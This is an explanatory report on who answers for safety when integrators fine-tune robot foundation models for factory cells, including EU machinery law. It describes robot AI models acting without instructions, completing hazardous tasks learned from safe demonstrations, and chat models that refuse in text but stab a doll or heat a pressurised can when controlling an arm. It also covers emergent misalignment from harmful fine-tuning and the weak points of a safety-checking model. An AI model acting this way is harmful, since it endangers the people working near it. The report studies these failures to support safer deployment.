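# Who is responsible for safety when integrators adapt robot foundation models for industry

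## What is a robot foundation model, and who handles it before it reaches a factory?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that its developer trains on data from many tasks and robots, so that somebody else can adapt it to a job the developer never saw. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Several VLAs are free to download. Manufacturers want them for work that varies too much to program economically. *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, November 2026) reports that the German industrial group Siemens is developing robots that use foundation models to unpack factory deliveries.

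A VLA usually passes from its developer to an integrator before it reaches the factory. The integrator is the firm that combines the robot arm, tool, software and safeguards into a working "cell" for one particular job. Integrators have always configured the controllers they buy, but with a VLA they also retrain the product, a step called fine-tuning. Responsibility for the safety of the result depends on what that retraining changes and who can monitor it.

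*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) explains why the retraining is needed. It ranks robot control on five levels: fixed trajectories, programs that adjust to sensors, learned systems for a single problem, foundation models that need some fine-tuning, and generalists that would need only an instruction or a demonstration on the spot. Current models are at the fourth level, and even the best-rated meet only a fraction of the survey's criteria for industrial use.

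### From camera image to movement

An ordinary industrial robot follows a fixed program. *Physical AI*, an overview of the rules for robots by the law firm CMS, describes a robot that welds the same point every time and stops if the workpiece is out of position. An engineer specifies the positions, speeds and conditions, and a second engineer can read them and work out what the arm will do. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) notes that explicitly programmed control works well in structured, predictable surroundings but needs reprogramming when they change.

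A VLA has no such script. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA of the same name, built at the American company Physical Intelligence. Its inputs are two or three camera images, a text instruction, and the current angles of the robot's joints. A vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, converts the images and instruction into numbers. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses those numbers and the joint angles to produce a chunk of the next 50 movement commands. At the top rate of 50 commands a second, one chunk covers a second of motion. The model then computes another chunk from new images.

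The action expert starts each chunk from random numbers and corrects them in ten small steps:

A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

Here A is the chunk, o is everything the robot observes (images, instruction, joint angles), and τ runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, a finished movement. The term v is the direction of correction, which the network has to learn. In the training method, called flow matching, the developer mixes noise into a recorded robot movement and trains the network to predict the direction from the mixture back to the recording.

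π0 is built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google with 3 billion weights (the numbers adjusted during training). The action expert adds 300 million. Physical Intelligence trained the combination on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and kept PaliGemma as the base for the successor model in *π0.5* (2025). The chip company NVIDIA (2026) gave its open model GR00T N1.7 a similar two-part design and used 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands to train it.

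For safety, the model is very different from a program. Nobody can read 3.3 billion weights the way an engineer reads code, so in practice people find out what the arm will do by running it. Because every chunk starts from noise, the same scene can lead to different movements on different runs. The instruction is also just another input, so if a worker says "wait", the arm waits only if training has tied that word to waiting, and no line of code guarantees that it will.

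### How an integrator fine-tunes a model

The example cell in this report is hypothetical but close to set-ups that researchers have built. A worker assembles small machines at a bench beside a collaborative arm, which is designed to share space with people and has no fence around it. The arm sorts a mixed delivery of bolts, bearings and stamped steel brackets into bins, and puts whatever the worker needs next on a supply tray between them. To control the arm, the integrator downloads an open-weight VLA, meaning one whose weights anyone can copy and change, and fine-tunes it on 300 demonstrations. A safety-rated layer of conventional certified hardware and software limits the arm's speed, force and reach, whatever the model commands.

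First, someone demonstrates the job by steering the arm through it by remote control while a computer records images, joint positions and commands. Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with π0 and a UR5e, a collaborative arm from the Danish company Universal Robots. One of their four tasks was to pick the right bolt from a tray of bolts and drop it in a bin. They recorded 200 demonstrations per task, about five and a half hours in total. NVIDIA used 402 demonstrations for *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a version of GR00T that picks up and places an apple.

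Fine-tuning can take more than a few hundred episodes. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 at a Siemens factory in Erlangen to put accessory bags into product boxes. They collected 2,535 episodes on site, but the success rate still fell short of their expectations.

Next the integrator decides how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which requires data-centre hardware for a model of this size. A less demanding method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction, so the layer computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. Ferchau and colleagues found no significant loss of performance from LoRA as long as they fully retrained the part of the network that processes images. The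 method cut the number of trained weights to 15% and the memory for weights and training state from 36.2 to 10.8 GiB, which fits on one consumer graphics card.

It is also possible to train only the action expert and freeze the vision-language model. Results here conflict:

- On the UR5e, freezing it was ruinous. Ferchau and colleagues measured average task progress of 0.15, where 1 would mean completing every step of every trial.
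- In simulation, Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, found that freezing cost π0 and π0.5 between 23 and 56 percentage points of success, but recent GR00T models at most 6.
- Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, recommend freezing it even for π0.5, provided that a round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) follows. They too worked in simulation.

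Chand and Villa Floran suspect that the developers' choices explain the gap between the model families. NVIDIA kept the vision-language model largely frozen during the original training, while Physical Intelligence trained both parts together. They cannot confirm this, because the released models differ in many other ways and training new ones for comparison would cost too much. Integrators face the same problem, since the best way to adapt a model seems to depend on developers' choices whose effects integrators can only infer.

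The next step is testing, which mostly measures task success. Zhu and colleagues worked in three rounds, from a sparsely filled bin to one as cluttered as in production, and moved on only when the model reached a 70% success rate. Between rounds, they recorded 242 extra episodes of recovery from typical mistakes. Ferchau and colleagues ran 20 physical trials per task for each version of the model. That is enough to compare training methods reasonably but a small number for judging reliability, because a model that passed all 20 could still, at 95% confidence, have a true failure rate of nearly one in seven.

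Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and according to Kuramshin and colleagues the usual practice is to deploy the one with the highest success rate. A success rate does not measure how the robot did the job. In their simulated task of screwing in a light bulb, robots running the earliest checkpoints turned the bulb with the palm of the hand instead of grasping it, and these attempts still counted as successes.

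Finally, the integrator exports the chosen checkpoint with its camera settings and scaling values, and installs them on the cell's computer. In the example cell, the model's weights then stay fixed during operation. But if there is a new part or the bench changes, the integrator may have to record more demonstrations and fine-tune the model again. That produces different weights, so the old test results are no longer good evidence for the new version.

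### Malfunction and alignment failure

The failures Zhu and colleagues counted in Erlangen were malfunctions, meaning a part breaks or a movement misses its target. In 23% of the failed runs, the arm picked up several bags at once because the model could not detect where one transparent bag ended and the next began. In 15%, the bag did not go fully into the box.

In an alignment failure, the robot competently does something its makers and users would not want. Suppose the integrator's staff recorded all 300 demonstrations for the example cell with nobody at the bench, so the supply tray was always free. After fine-tuning, the arm carries a sharp-edged bracket to the tray and sets it down precisely, within its speed and force limits, while the worker's hand is there. A test that checks only whether the right part reached the right place would record a success. An integrator could make this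 mistake without being unusually careless. The original model may have held back near a hand until fine-tuning removed that tendency, or it may never have had it.

The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart from outside. If the gripper blocked the camera's view of the hand, the same movement was a perception malfunction. The worker would notice no difference, but the remedy would be another camera rather than new demonstrations with hands in them to fill a gap in the old ones.

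Black and colleagues use "aligned" for the stage at which developers fine-tune language models on curated data to get the behaviour they want, and they apply the same division of labour to robots. In this sense, an integrator that teaches an arm to sort brackets is also doing alignment work, although it probably doesn't think of it that way.

### The chain of parties

At least five kinds of organisation shape the example cell before the worker sits down beside it. The chain can start with a company other than the robot model's developer. GR00T N1.7 is built on NVIDIA's vision-language model Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which NVIDIA made by further training Qwen3-VL-2B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

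| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the vision-language model | The images and text behind the model's general knowledge | Its own training data and tests | Which robots others build on the model |
| Model developer (of the robot foundation model) | Robot data, design, released weights, licence terms | The original training and its own robot tests | The integrator's demonstrations, the fine-tuned weights, the cell |
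| Maker of the arm | Joints, controller, built-in speed and force limits | How the arm carries out commands | Which model sends the commands, what the gripper holds |
| Integrator | Demonstrations, choice of weights to train, tests, tool, layout, safeguards | The fine-tuned model and the cell as built | Most of the original training data |
| Factory operator | Work routine, staffing, parts, lighting, upkeep | Daily use and near misses | How others trained and tested the model, beyond what they pass on |

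One company can fill several of these roles. In Erlangen, Siemens both adapted the model and ran the factory, so whoever noticed a problem on the line could in principle speak directly to whoever had recorded the demonstrations. When the roles belong to separate firms, the firms tend not to share what they know, for commercial reasons. Demonstrations can reveal a customer's products and methods, and Ferchau and colleagues present LoRA partly as a way to avoid sending such data to an outside cloud provider. As fine-tuning gets cheaper, integrators have less reason to involve anyone else, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a given robot cell exists.

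The integrator does not get much more from suppliers further up the chain. According to a user-hosted copy of NVIDIA's model description, GR00T N1.7 was trained on 13 datasets, which the description covers only in general terms. NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and tells those who build its models into larger systems to retest them with data from the intended use. It supplies the underlying vision-language model "as is" and makes users responsible for integrating it safely.

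In the example cell, the model developer is best placed to know how the original model behaved around people. Only the integrator knows that none of the demonstrations included a human hand. The arm's maker can state how hard the arm may press, but not that it will be holding a bracket with a sharp edge. The operator finds out that workers reach into the tray early when the line is running late. Even if each of them does its own part properly, the bracket could still come down on a worker's hand. Somebody has to combine this information, and the others have to share what they know. CMS points out that EU law assigns duties by role, to the manufacturer, integrator or operator. The open question is whether those duties fall on a party that can find out what it needs to know.

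## What can go wrong when an integrator fine-tunes the model?

The demonstrations in the example cell show only the job going well, with no hand near the tray. Ordinary fine-tuning data looks like this, but harmless demonstrations can still produce a dangerous robot. HazardArena, a simulated benchmark from April 2026, shows that a model that learns a movement from safe examples will usually also make that movement where it is dangerous.

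### Safe demonstrations, hazardous results

HazardArena consists of paired scenes with the same objects, layout and required movement, but one scene in each pair is harmless and the other is hazardous. In one pair, the arm pours a liquid into a container in the harmless version and onto a powered device in the hazardous one. A robot that can physically do one can do the other, so a model that can detect the danger should behave differently in the two. The benchmark has 51 tasks in seven categories: electrical, fire, chemical, personal injury, privacy, property and food.

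The HazardArena team fine-tuned four VLAs on 600 demonstrations, 100 for each of six safe tasks. They kept the hazardous versions out of training altogether. Then they ran each task up to 300 times, half in the safe version and half in the hazardous one, and compared an early checkpoint with the final one. "Success" in a hazardous scene means that the robot completed the hazard. These are the averages over the six tasks:

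| Model | Safe version, early → final | Hazardous version, early → final |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% → 6.7% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 3.8% → 22.5% | 2.2% → 18.8% |
| NORA | 4.0% → 24.5% | 3.2% → 18.7% |
| π0 | 3.2% → 31.0% | 0.7% → 25.8% |

Success rates on the safe and hazardous versions of the tasks rose together during training. By the end, each model's success rate on the hazardous version was roughly 70% to 85% of its rate on the safe one. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, π0 succeeded in 47% of safe runs and 44% of hazardous runs.

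Even the small remaining gap is weak evidence of caution, because a robot can fail to do something dangerous by fumbling it. The team therefore recorded two earlier events in each run: an "attempt", when the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, and a "commit", when the arm or the object reached the position just before the irreversible step, such as the mouth of the socket. In the outlet task, π0 made an attempt in 93% of runs in both versions and committed in 78% of safe runs and 80% of hazardous ones. Most of the hazardous runs that failed did so after that point or very near it. In the benchmark's closest task to the example cell, where the arm moves an object to a baby, π0 reached the handover position in 92% of safe runs and 94% of hazardous ones.

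The results look different for the task of putting an egg in a microwave. π0 committed in only 11% of runs, compared with 35% in the safe version, and NORA committed in 8%, compared with 48%. This could reflect some remaining useful knowledge about eggs, or an egg may just be harder to carry than the object in the safe version.

The same failure appeared when the team tested π0 on a physical arm, a Franka Panda, with five groups of tasks and 100 trials for each instruction. They used a soft mannequin for the baby, disconnected the power strip from the mains and left the cigarette unlit. An experimenter labelled the videos and counted separately the runs in which the arm began the hazardous movement but stalled, because a low completion rate on a long task can hide a clearly dangerous plan.

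The early checkpoints seldom completed hazardous tasks, but they seldom completed any task, so these results don't show that fine-tuning made the models less careful. Fine-tuning taught the models how to carry out tasks without teaching them when they should.

### From the kitchen to the workbench

HazardArena uses household scenes, with pets, babies, microwaves and wine glasses, so its percentages are weak evidence about factories. A robot cell has fewer kinds of object and a fixed layout, and the integrator can use the parts list to identify sharp parts in advance. The integrator also has a safety-rated layer, which the benchmark lacks.

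HazardArena's training method also applies to industrial robots. HazardArena used a few hundred demonstrations, all of them harmless, and one of its models was π0, which Ferchau and colleagues fine-tuned to sort bolts. The same kind of hazard can arise in industry too, because a robot setting a bracket down on the supply tray makes the same movement whether or not a hand is there.

The example cell is harder than the benchmark in one respect. Many of HazardArena's dangers are visible in the instruction, such as an instruction to put a fork into a power strip. In the cell, the instruction and the part stay the same, and the only warning is a hand in the camera image, which may appear when the movement is already half finished.

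### Two attempted remedies

HazardArena tested a second model that checks the robot model's actions before they are carried out. This checker, a vision-language model, receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the intended action, and returns "allow" or "refuse". If it refuses, the system holds the arm still. The larger of the two checkers tested caught 83% of hazardous scenes and wrongly stopped 14% of safe ones. It did well on electrical hazards but caught none of the cases where the robot threw away something valuable, such as a gold ring.

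This is less promising for the bracket. Given only the image, the larger model caught 24% of hazards, so it seems to have relied mostly on the text, which is harmless in the cell. The check also took about three seconds, much longer than a worker needs to put a hand in a tray. The system repeated it only every 20 or so control steps and reused the last result in between.

The team also tried hand-written rules about which objects must not be brought together. These stopped every hazard, as expected, since the team wrote them for those hazards, and they did not reduce performance on the safe tasks. An integrator with a short parts list can write such rules more easily than the maker of a household robot. However, a rule like "no sharp parts to the tray while a hand is in it" works only if the robot can reliably detect hands.

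The other remedy is to include refusals in the training data. The HazardArena team combined equal numbers of safe demonstrations and demonstrations in which the arm begins normally, approaches the danger and then returns to its home position. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, later tested a version of this idea under harder conditions. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, they forbade one task at a time, let the original model start it, and then handed control to the retrained model partway through.

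The original model finished the forbidden task in 99.7% of runs. The model trained to return home still finished it in 11.6% of runs, and 4.1% of runs included a physical incident such as a dropped object. Some models trained with other methods never turned on a forbidden stove when they started the task from scratch, but turned it on every time they took over partway through.

Liu and colleagues got better results by teaching the model to stay still. They took demonstrations of the forbidden task and replaced the correct action at every step with one that keeps the robot in place and the gripper unchanged. They trained the model on these together with unaltered demonstrations of the permitted tasks. The robot then completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs, with no recorded drops, while success on permitted tasks stayed at 97% and 93% in the two groups of tasks they examined most closely.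 The method also worked in a setting where forbidden and permitted demonstrations could share the same instruction but differed in the scene.

That last result is encouraging for the example cell, because it suggests that an integrator could record demonstrations with a dummy hand in the tray and label them "hold". But this only works if somebody thinks of the hazard first and holding is the right response. Liu and colleagues checked this for each task before training. Holding a bracket in the air above somebody's fingers is much better than dropping it, but if the edge is already resting on the fingers, the arm should probably lift.

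### Why the arm keeps going

A fine-tuned model may move a robot arm even without an instruction, when a worker might expect the robot to stand still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six fine-tuned models an empty instruction 200 times each, and the arm started moving in all 1,200 runs. Five of the six models often completed a task nobody had asked for, including π0.5 in 94% of runs and NVIDIA's own version of GR00T N1.7 in 43.5%. Given impossible instructions such as "paint the cabinet red", two versions of GR00T completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs.

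The fine-tuning data contains no examples in which the robot should do nothing. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the job is done, so every training input is paired with a movement. Some teams even delete the moments when the robot stands still. The usual tests do not reveal this gap because they measure only whether the robot does what it is told.

Jang and colleagues first tried changing only the prompt, starting each instruction with a request to stay still unless there was a task to do. None of the six models stayed still, and three completed more unrequested tasks than before. They then fine-tuned GR00T on data in which 15% of the instructions were replaced with blanks, vague phrases or nonsense, and the correct response to these was to hold still. The resulting models no longer completed tasks when given such instructions, but they had not learned to recognize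 when a task was impossible. When the instruction named an object that was not there, they still completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs.

The team also got uneven results when it trained three models on the same data, changing only the random seed. One stayed in place in at least 87.5% of runs on each kind of meaningless input. Another did so in between 1% and 57% of runs, depending on the input. Its failures were mostly slow drifts of the arm that didn't touch anything. An integrator who retrains a model for a new part therefore can't assume that it will hold still as well as the last one did, even if the training procedure is identical.

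Fine-tuning can also weaken the link between the instruction and the movement. If the parts always lie in the same places, a model can learn the places and ignore the words. Several groups have found this:

- *LangForce* describes a model trained without any instructions at all. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for a model that had them (*LangForce* (2026) calls this an illusion of instruction following).
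- In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), the experimenters swapped the name of the fruit that a fine-tuned robot was meant to pick up. It reached for the original fruit in ten runs out of ten.
- The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, warns that extensive fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks can raise task performance while making the model less sensitive to language.

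The effect depends on the data. In the LIBERO tasks that Jang and colleagues used, ten different instructions share one kitchen layout, so the instruction is the only clue to which task the robot should do. On these tasks, the two GR00T models switched to a different task on request in 92% and 96% of runs. An integrator can copy this by recording demonstrations of different instructions with the same arrangement of parts. It is more doubtful that the arm would also obey a correction about *how* to do the job, such as "further from my hand". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that training teaches models to use language mainly as a label for the task, because the instruction stays the same while the movements change.

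The Qwen report offers another remedy, which is to mix some of the original training data that resembles the new job into the fine-tuning set. This is sensible, but only the model developer can supply that data or do the mixing.

### What a VLA forgets

Developers build VLAs on vision-language models partly so that the robot will inherit general knowledge about the world. Much of that knowledge doesn't seem to carry over to the robot's actions. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) turned 1,720 picture questions into a simple robot task. The simulated arm sees two pictures and a question, and answers by putting a cube on one of them. The task needs little dexterity, and random guessing would get 50% of the answers right.

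Most of the seven VLAs in the study could handle colour. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, scored 89% on colour but did worse than its source model, Prismatic, on traffic signs (46% against 76%), emotions (48% against 82%) and questions about living things (52% against 82%). On most subjects, the source models scored roughly 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the VLAs.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the source models answered in text, while the VLAs had to move a cube. The gap therefore includes any difficulty the VLAs had in turning an answer into a movement. The comparison can't show whether π0 forgot anything, because its source model, PaliGemma, scored close to 50% on every subject and so showed no knowledge in this test that π0 could have lost.

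Kachaev and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activity of each layer of the models. The classifiers could often pick out the right answer from the middle layers, but they did worse closer to the layers that produce the movement. So at least some of the knowledge is still in the model but doesn't affect what the arm does. This fits the approach of *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), which tries to recover lost abilities by merging the weights of two models without retraining either.

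*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic and found that OpenVLA had lost the most knowledge about traffic signs, arrows, public-information signs and weather, and none about colour. The paper plausibly attributes this to the robot training data, in which tasks require colour to find objects but almost never require knowing what a sign means. If the same holds in a factory, an arm might find the box with the yellow label without treating the label as a warning.

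Kachaev and colleagues tested most of the models as their developers released them. This matters for responsibility because the weaknesses in those models existed before any integrator changed the weights. Models whose developers had kept some image-and-text training alongside the robot data generally did better. The best of them, Magma, scored 80% on traffic signs and 77% on living things.

Further fine-tuning did not help and may have done more damage. After OpenVLA was trained on a small pick-and-place dataset, its colour score fell from 89% to 82% and its score on telling the time fell from 49% to 37%. The second drop is hard to attribute to lost knowledge, because a model that knew nothing could score 50% by guessing. The test counts a cube that lands on neither picture as a wrong answer, so part of the fall may reflect worse placement.

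*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) offers some evidence to the contrary, arguing that these models forget surprisingly little when they learn one task after another. Both findings can be true. After learning to sort bolts, a robot may still remember how to stack cups but have lost the knowledge it needs to recognize when it shouldn't stack them.

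### Harmful data is a different problem

Some of the most alarming results about fine-tuning come from experiments with deliberately harmful data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a vision-language model that answers in text, on 1,500 examples of racist remarks about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated pictures. Another AI model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.37 to 70.71.

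When only a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the score still reached 39.12. The paper gives the same figure for a separate experiment with a smaller LoRA correction, so one of the two may be an error. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered the fully misaligned model's score from 70.71 to 40.79, still well above its level before the misalignment.

An ordinary integrator does nothing like this. Demonstrations of sorting brackets are not hateful or malicious, and the experiment used a language model, not one that controls a robot arm. The effect may also be fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in language models but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Much of the apparent quick recovery vanished once they controlled for answer length.

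The closest factory equivalent would be bad habits in the demonstrations. Someone steering the arm at the end of a shift might swing parts over the bench to save a second, and the model would learn to do the same. That is a good reason to review recordings before training on them. These experiments do not support the much stronger claim that a few careless demonstrations would make a robot generally malicious.

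The finding about incomplete recovery is more relevant to integrators, because they start from weights that someone else trained. A hidden defect in a base model can survive fine-tuning. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the demonstrations used to train VLAs may come from unvetted sources.

### Was there any safe behaviour to lose?

Saying that fine-tuning "erodes" a model's safety assumes that the base model was careful in the first place. The description often fits chat models, because their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Gulati and Raval cite earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened those refusals. For robot models, the evidence that the base model was careful is poor.

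In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) let seven leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, control a two-armed robot without fine-tuning. The five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing a baby doll. The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text for instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the time when controlling a simulated robot, depending on how they issued commands. Results were similar on a physical robot, where the models refused in 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the gripper's position.

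The models' caution in conversation did not carry over to movement, even though their weights were the same in both conditions. In 174 physical runs in which a model complied with the request to heat the can, its output never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models named these dangers when asked in text.

In the transcripts, models most often failed to refuse because they had misidentified the object, which counts here as a malfunction of perception. Sometimes, though, a model recognised the doll and stabbed it anyway. Of 214 refusals on safety grounds, only 12 came after the task had started. If models check for danger mainly at the start, they are likely to miss a worker's hand that appears later.

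The same gap appears when the action is as simple as pointing to part of an image. Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models either to answer a harmful question about an image or to point to the relevant spot in it. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the models only had to point.

These models are not VLAs, and VLAs may differ from them in either direction. But a VLA learns its movements by copying demonstrations, so it has even less opportunity to learn refusal. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. When they left out the "hold" examples and continued ordinary training on permitted tasks only, the model still completed the forbidden task in 99.7% to 100% of runs, the same as before.

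Fine-tuning a current VLA probably adds skill to a model that had little caution to begin with. This could change. Gatys and Palaskar used targeted training to raise refusals to point by between 64 and 95 percentage points in two models, so developers can evidently teach caution in outputs other than text. Results from chat models suggest that if robot developers start doing the same, integrators could remove that caution through fine-tuning without noticing.

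### Where each failure comes from

Some of the failures in this section are already in the model when the integrator downloads it, some come from the integrator's data, and some arise only from the combination of the two.

| Failure | Origin | Who could do something about it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm does not act on what a sign or situation means | Mostly inherited | Model developer, by keeping image-and-text data in the training |
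| The arm follows the layout and ignores the instruction | Mostly fine-tuning | Integrator, with more varied demonstrations; developer, by sharing original data |
| The arm copies a demonstrator's bad habits | Fine-tuning | Integrator, by reviewing the recordings |
| The arm moves when it has no valid task | Both | Either, by including examples of holding still |
| The arm does a familiar job in a situation that makes it dangerous | Both | Developer, by teaching general caution; integrator, by covering the hazards of the cell |

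The original model probably had no tendency to hold back near a hand. If so, the bracket case belongs in the last row. The developer released a model without that tendency, and the integrator taught it to deliver sharp parts using examples that never included a hand. Either could have prevented the failure, and each could reasonably say that the other was better placed to do so. If the original model did hold back, fine-tuning alone caused the failure, and the integrator's position is much weaker.

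To check whether fine-tuning has made the model less cautious, the integrator could put a dummy hand in the tray and run both the original and fine-tuned models. But the original model probably can't do the job. If it never gets a bracket as far as the tray, it will avoid the hand only because it can't complete the task, just as HazardArena's early checkpoints completed almost no hazards. The integrator would therefore have to compare how often the original model starts moving towards an empty tray and towards an occupied one. Better evidence would come from the developer's tests of how the original model behaves when a person gets in the way of a task it can already do.

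## Who answers for a robot cell under EU machinery law?

Under EU machinery law, one firm, the "manufacturer", answers for the safety of a whole robot cell, including faults that began with a supplier. In the example cell, the manufacturer is the integrator. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 19 January 2027, and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces it the next day. The roles stay much the same, but the Regulation adds rules on software, machine learning and changes to a machine after delivery, all of which matter for a fine-tuned model.

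### How the Directive divides the work

A robot arm on its own has no gripper, task or fixed location, and nobody can judge whether it is safe without knowing what it will hold and who will be near it. Its maker therefore usually sells it as "partly completed machinery", with two documents. The declaration of incorporation lists the safety requirements the arm already meets and includes a warning not to use it until the finished machine complies. The assembly instructions explain how to build the arm into a machine safely.

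The integrator turns the arm into a machine by adding the gripper, cameras, model, bench and safety-rated layer, and so becomes the manufacturer of the cell. The integrator assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's own statement that a product meets EU requirements. For most machinery, no outside body has to check this work first.

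A company that builds a cell for itself takes on the same duties, because the European Union's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use. A company that adapts a model for its own production line, as Siemens did in Erlangen, can therefore be the cell's manufacturer.

The changeover in January has no grace period. According to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from a German maker of safety controls, manufacturers cannot choose between the old and new rules before or after the date. An integrator needs a declaration under the Directive for a cell delivered on 19 January, and under the Regulation for the same cell delivered a day later. By Pilz's reasoning, an arm already in the integrator's storeroom doesn't need new papers, because its maker has placed it on the market.

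### What the integrator has to assess

Under the Regulation, the integrator's risk assessment starts with the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. The integrator then identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and reduces the risk in a fixed order. It must first design out the hazards it can, then add protective measures against those that remain, and finally warn users about any remaining risk.

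In the example cell, workers reach into the supply tray early when the line is running late. That is predictable, so the integrator has to plan for it even if its instructions forbid it. It should first ask whether the bracket could arrive in a holder that covers the sharp edge. Failing that, it could fit a device that stops the arm while a hand is in the tray. A warning sign is the last resort. (ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adds technical detail.)

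The duty is the same whether the original model was never cautious near a hand or fine-tuning removed that caution. In the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, EU legislators justify putting the whole assessment on one firm, the manufacturer, on the grounds that it knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore best placed to do it. That reasoning holds for the gripper and the bench but only partly for a VLA, because the integrator has seen little of the original training data, though it knows its own 300 demonstrations.

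Public authorities would have a similar problem. They can ask the manufacturer for source code or programming logic when they need it to check compliance, but the Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which excludes a file of 3.3 billion weights. An authority could obtain the code that runs the model and still learn almost nothing about what the arm does near a person's hand.

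### Arms that lack only their software

The Regulation widens the definition of machinery to include machines that lack only their application software. Mensura's *A glance at the new Machinery Regulation*, from a Belgian occupational health service, takes this to cover collaborative robots without programming or an application. If that were right, makers of bare robot arms would have to assess and CE-mark them as finished machines.

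The text seems narrower than that. Software must be the only thing missing, and the manufacturer must have foreseen a specific application, which the recitals describe as the "well-defined operations for which the product is designed". An arm without a gripper or a defined job lacks more than software, so it should still count as partly completed machinery.

The wider definition better fits a vendor that sells an arm, gripper, cameras and bench together as a bolt-sorting station and leaves the customer to load the software. That vendor is the manufacturer of a complete machine, and the recitals indicate that its conformity assessment has to include the software. This is hard with a VLA that the customer will fine-tune, because the final weights don't exist at the time of the assessment. It is also unclear how the definition applies if the vendor advertises the station as able to learn any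 task, because such a product may have no "specific application".

### Where model weights fit

A VLA's developer supplies the part of the cell that determines the arm's movements. Machinery law applies directly to the developer only if the Regulation covers weights released on their own. On a plain reading of its definitions, it covers them only if the developer intends them for a safety function.

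| Category | What it requires | Do VLA weights fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application | No, they have no moving parts |
| Machinery lacking only its software | A machine that is otherwise complete | No, they are the missing software |
| Partly completed machinery | An assembly that cannot yet perform a specific application and is only for building into machinery | Apparently not, since a file of numbers is hardly an "assembly" |
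| Safety component | Hardware or software, supplied separately, that performs a safety function | Only if that is their purpose |

To count as a safety component, a part must also endanger people if it fails, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A model whose weights are released free of charge can still qualify, because free supply counts if it is part of a commercial activity. An ordinary VLA does not qualify because its purpose is to sort parts rather than to protect people, and arguably also because the cell cannot sort anything without it.

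The HazardArena experiments used a second model that checked the robot's actions and could refuse them. If a company sold such a checker separately to prevent injuries, the checker would probably be a safety component, and the company would then be a manufacturer with its own duties.

New weights probably do not count as "interchangeable equipment", though that category provides the best textual argument against this reading. It covers a device that an operator adds to a machine already in service to change its function, and new weights can give an arm a new function. But "device" suggests hardware, and the legislators expressly included software in the definition of safety components, which implies that they left it out of this one.

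The European Commission has given the reading some support. Its officials told national authorities and industry that AI which is not a safety feature falls outside the Regulation, according to the minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). Taken literally, that statement is too broad. Once the weights run in a cell, they are part of its control system, and the Regulation requires manufacturers to design control systems so that errors in their logic do not create hazardous situations, whether or not the software performs a safety function. IBF Solutions, an Austrian firm that sells compliance software, likewise advises manufacturers to include risks from AI in the assessment of the machine. The officials were not discussing weights that a developer releases on their own, and no court has yet been able to apply the definitions, which take effect in January.

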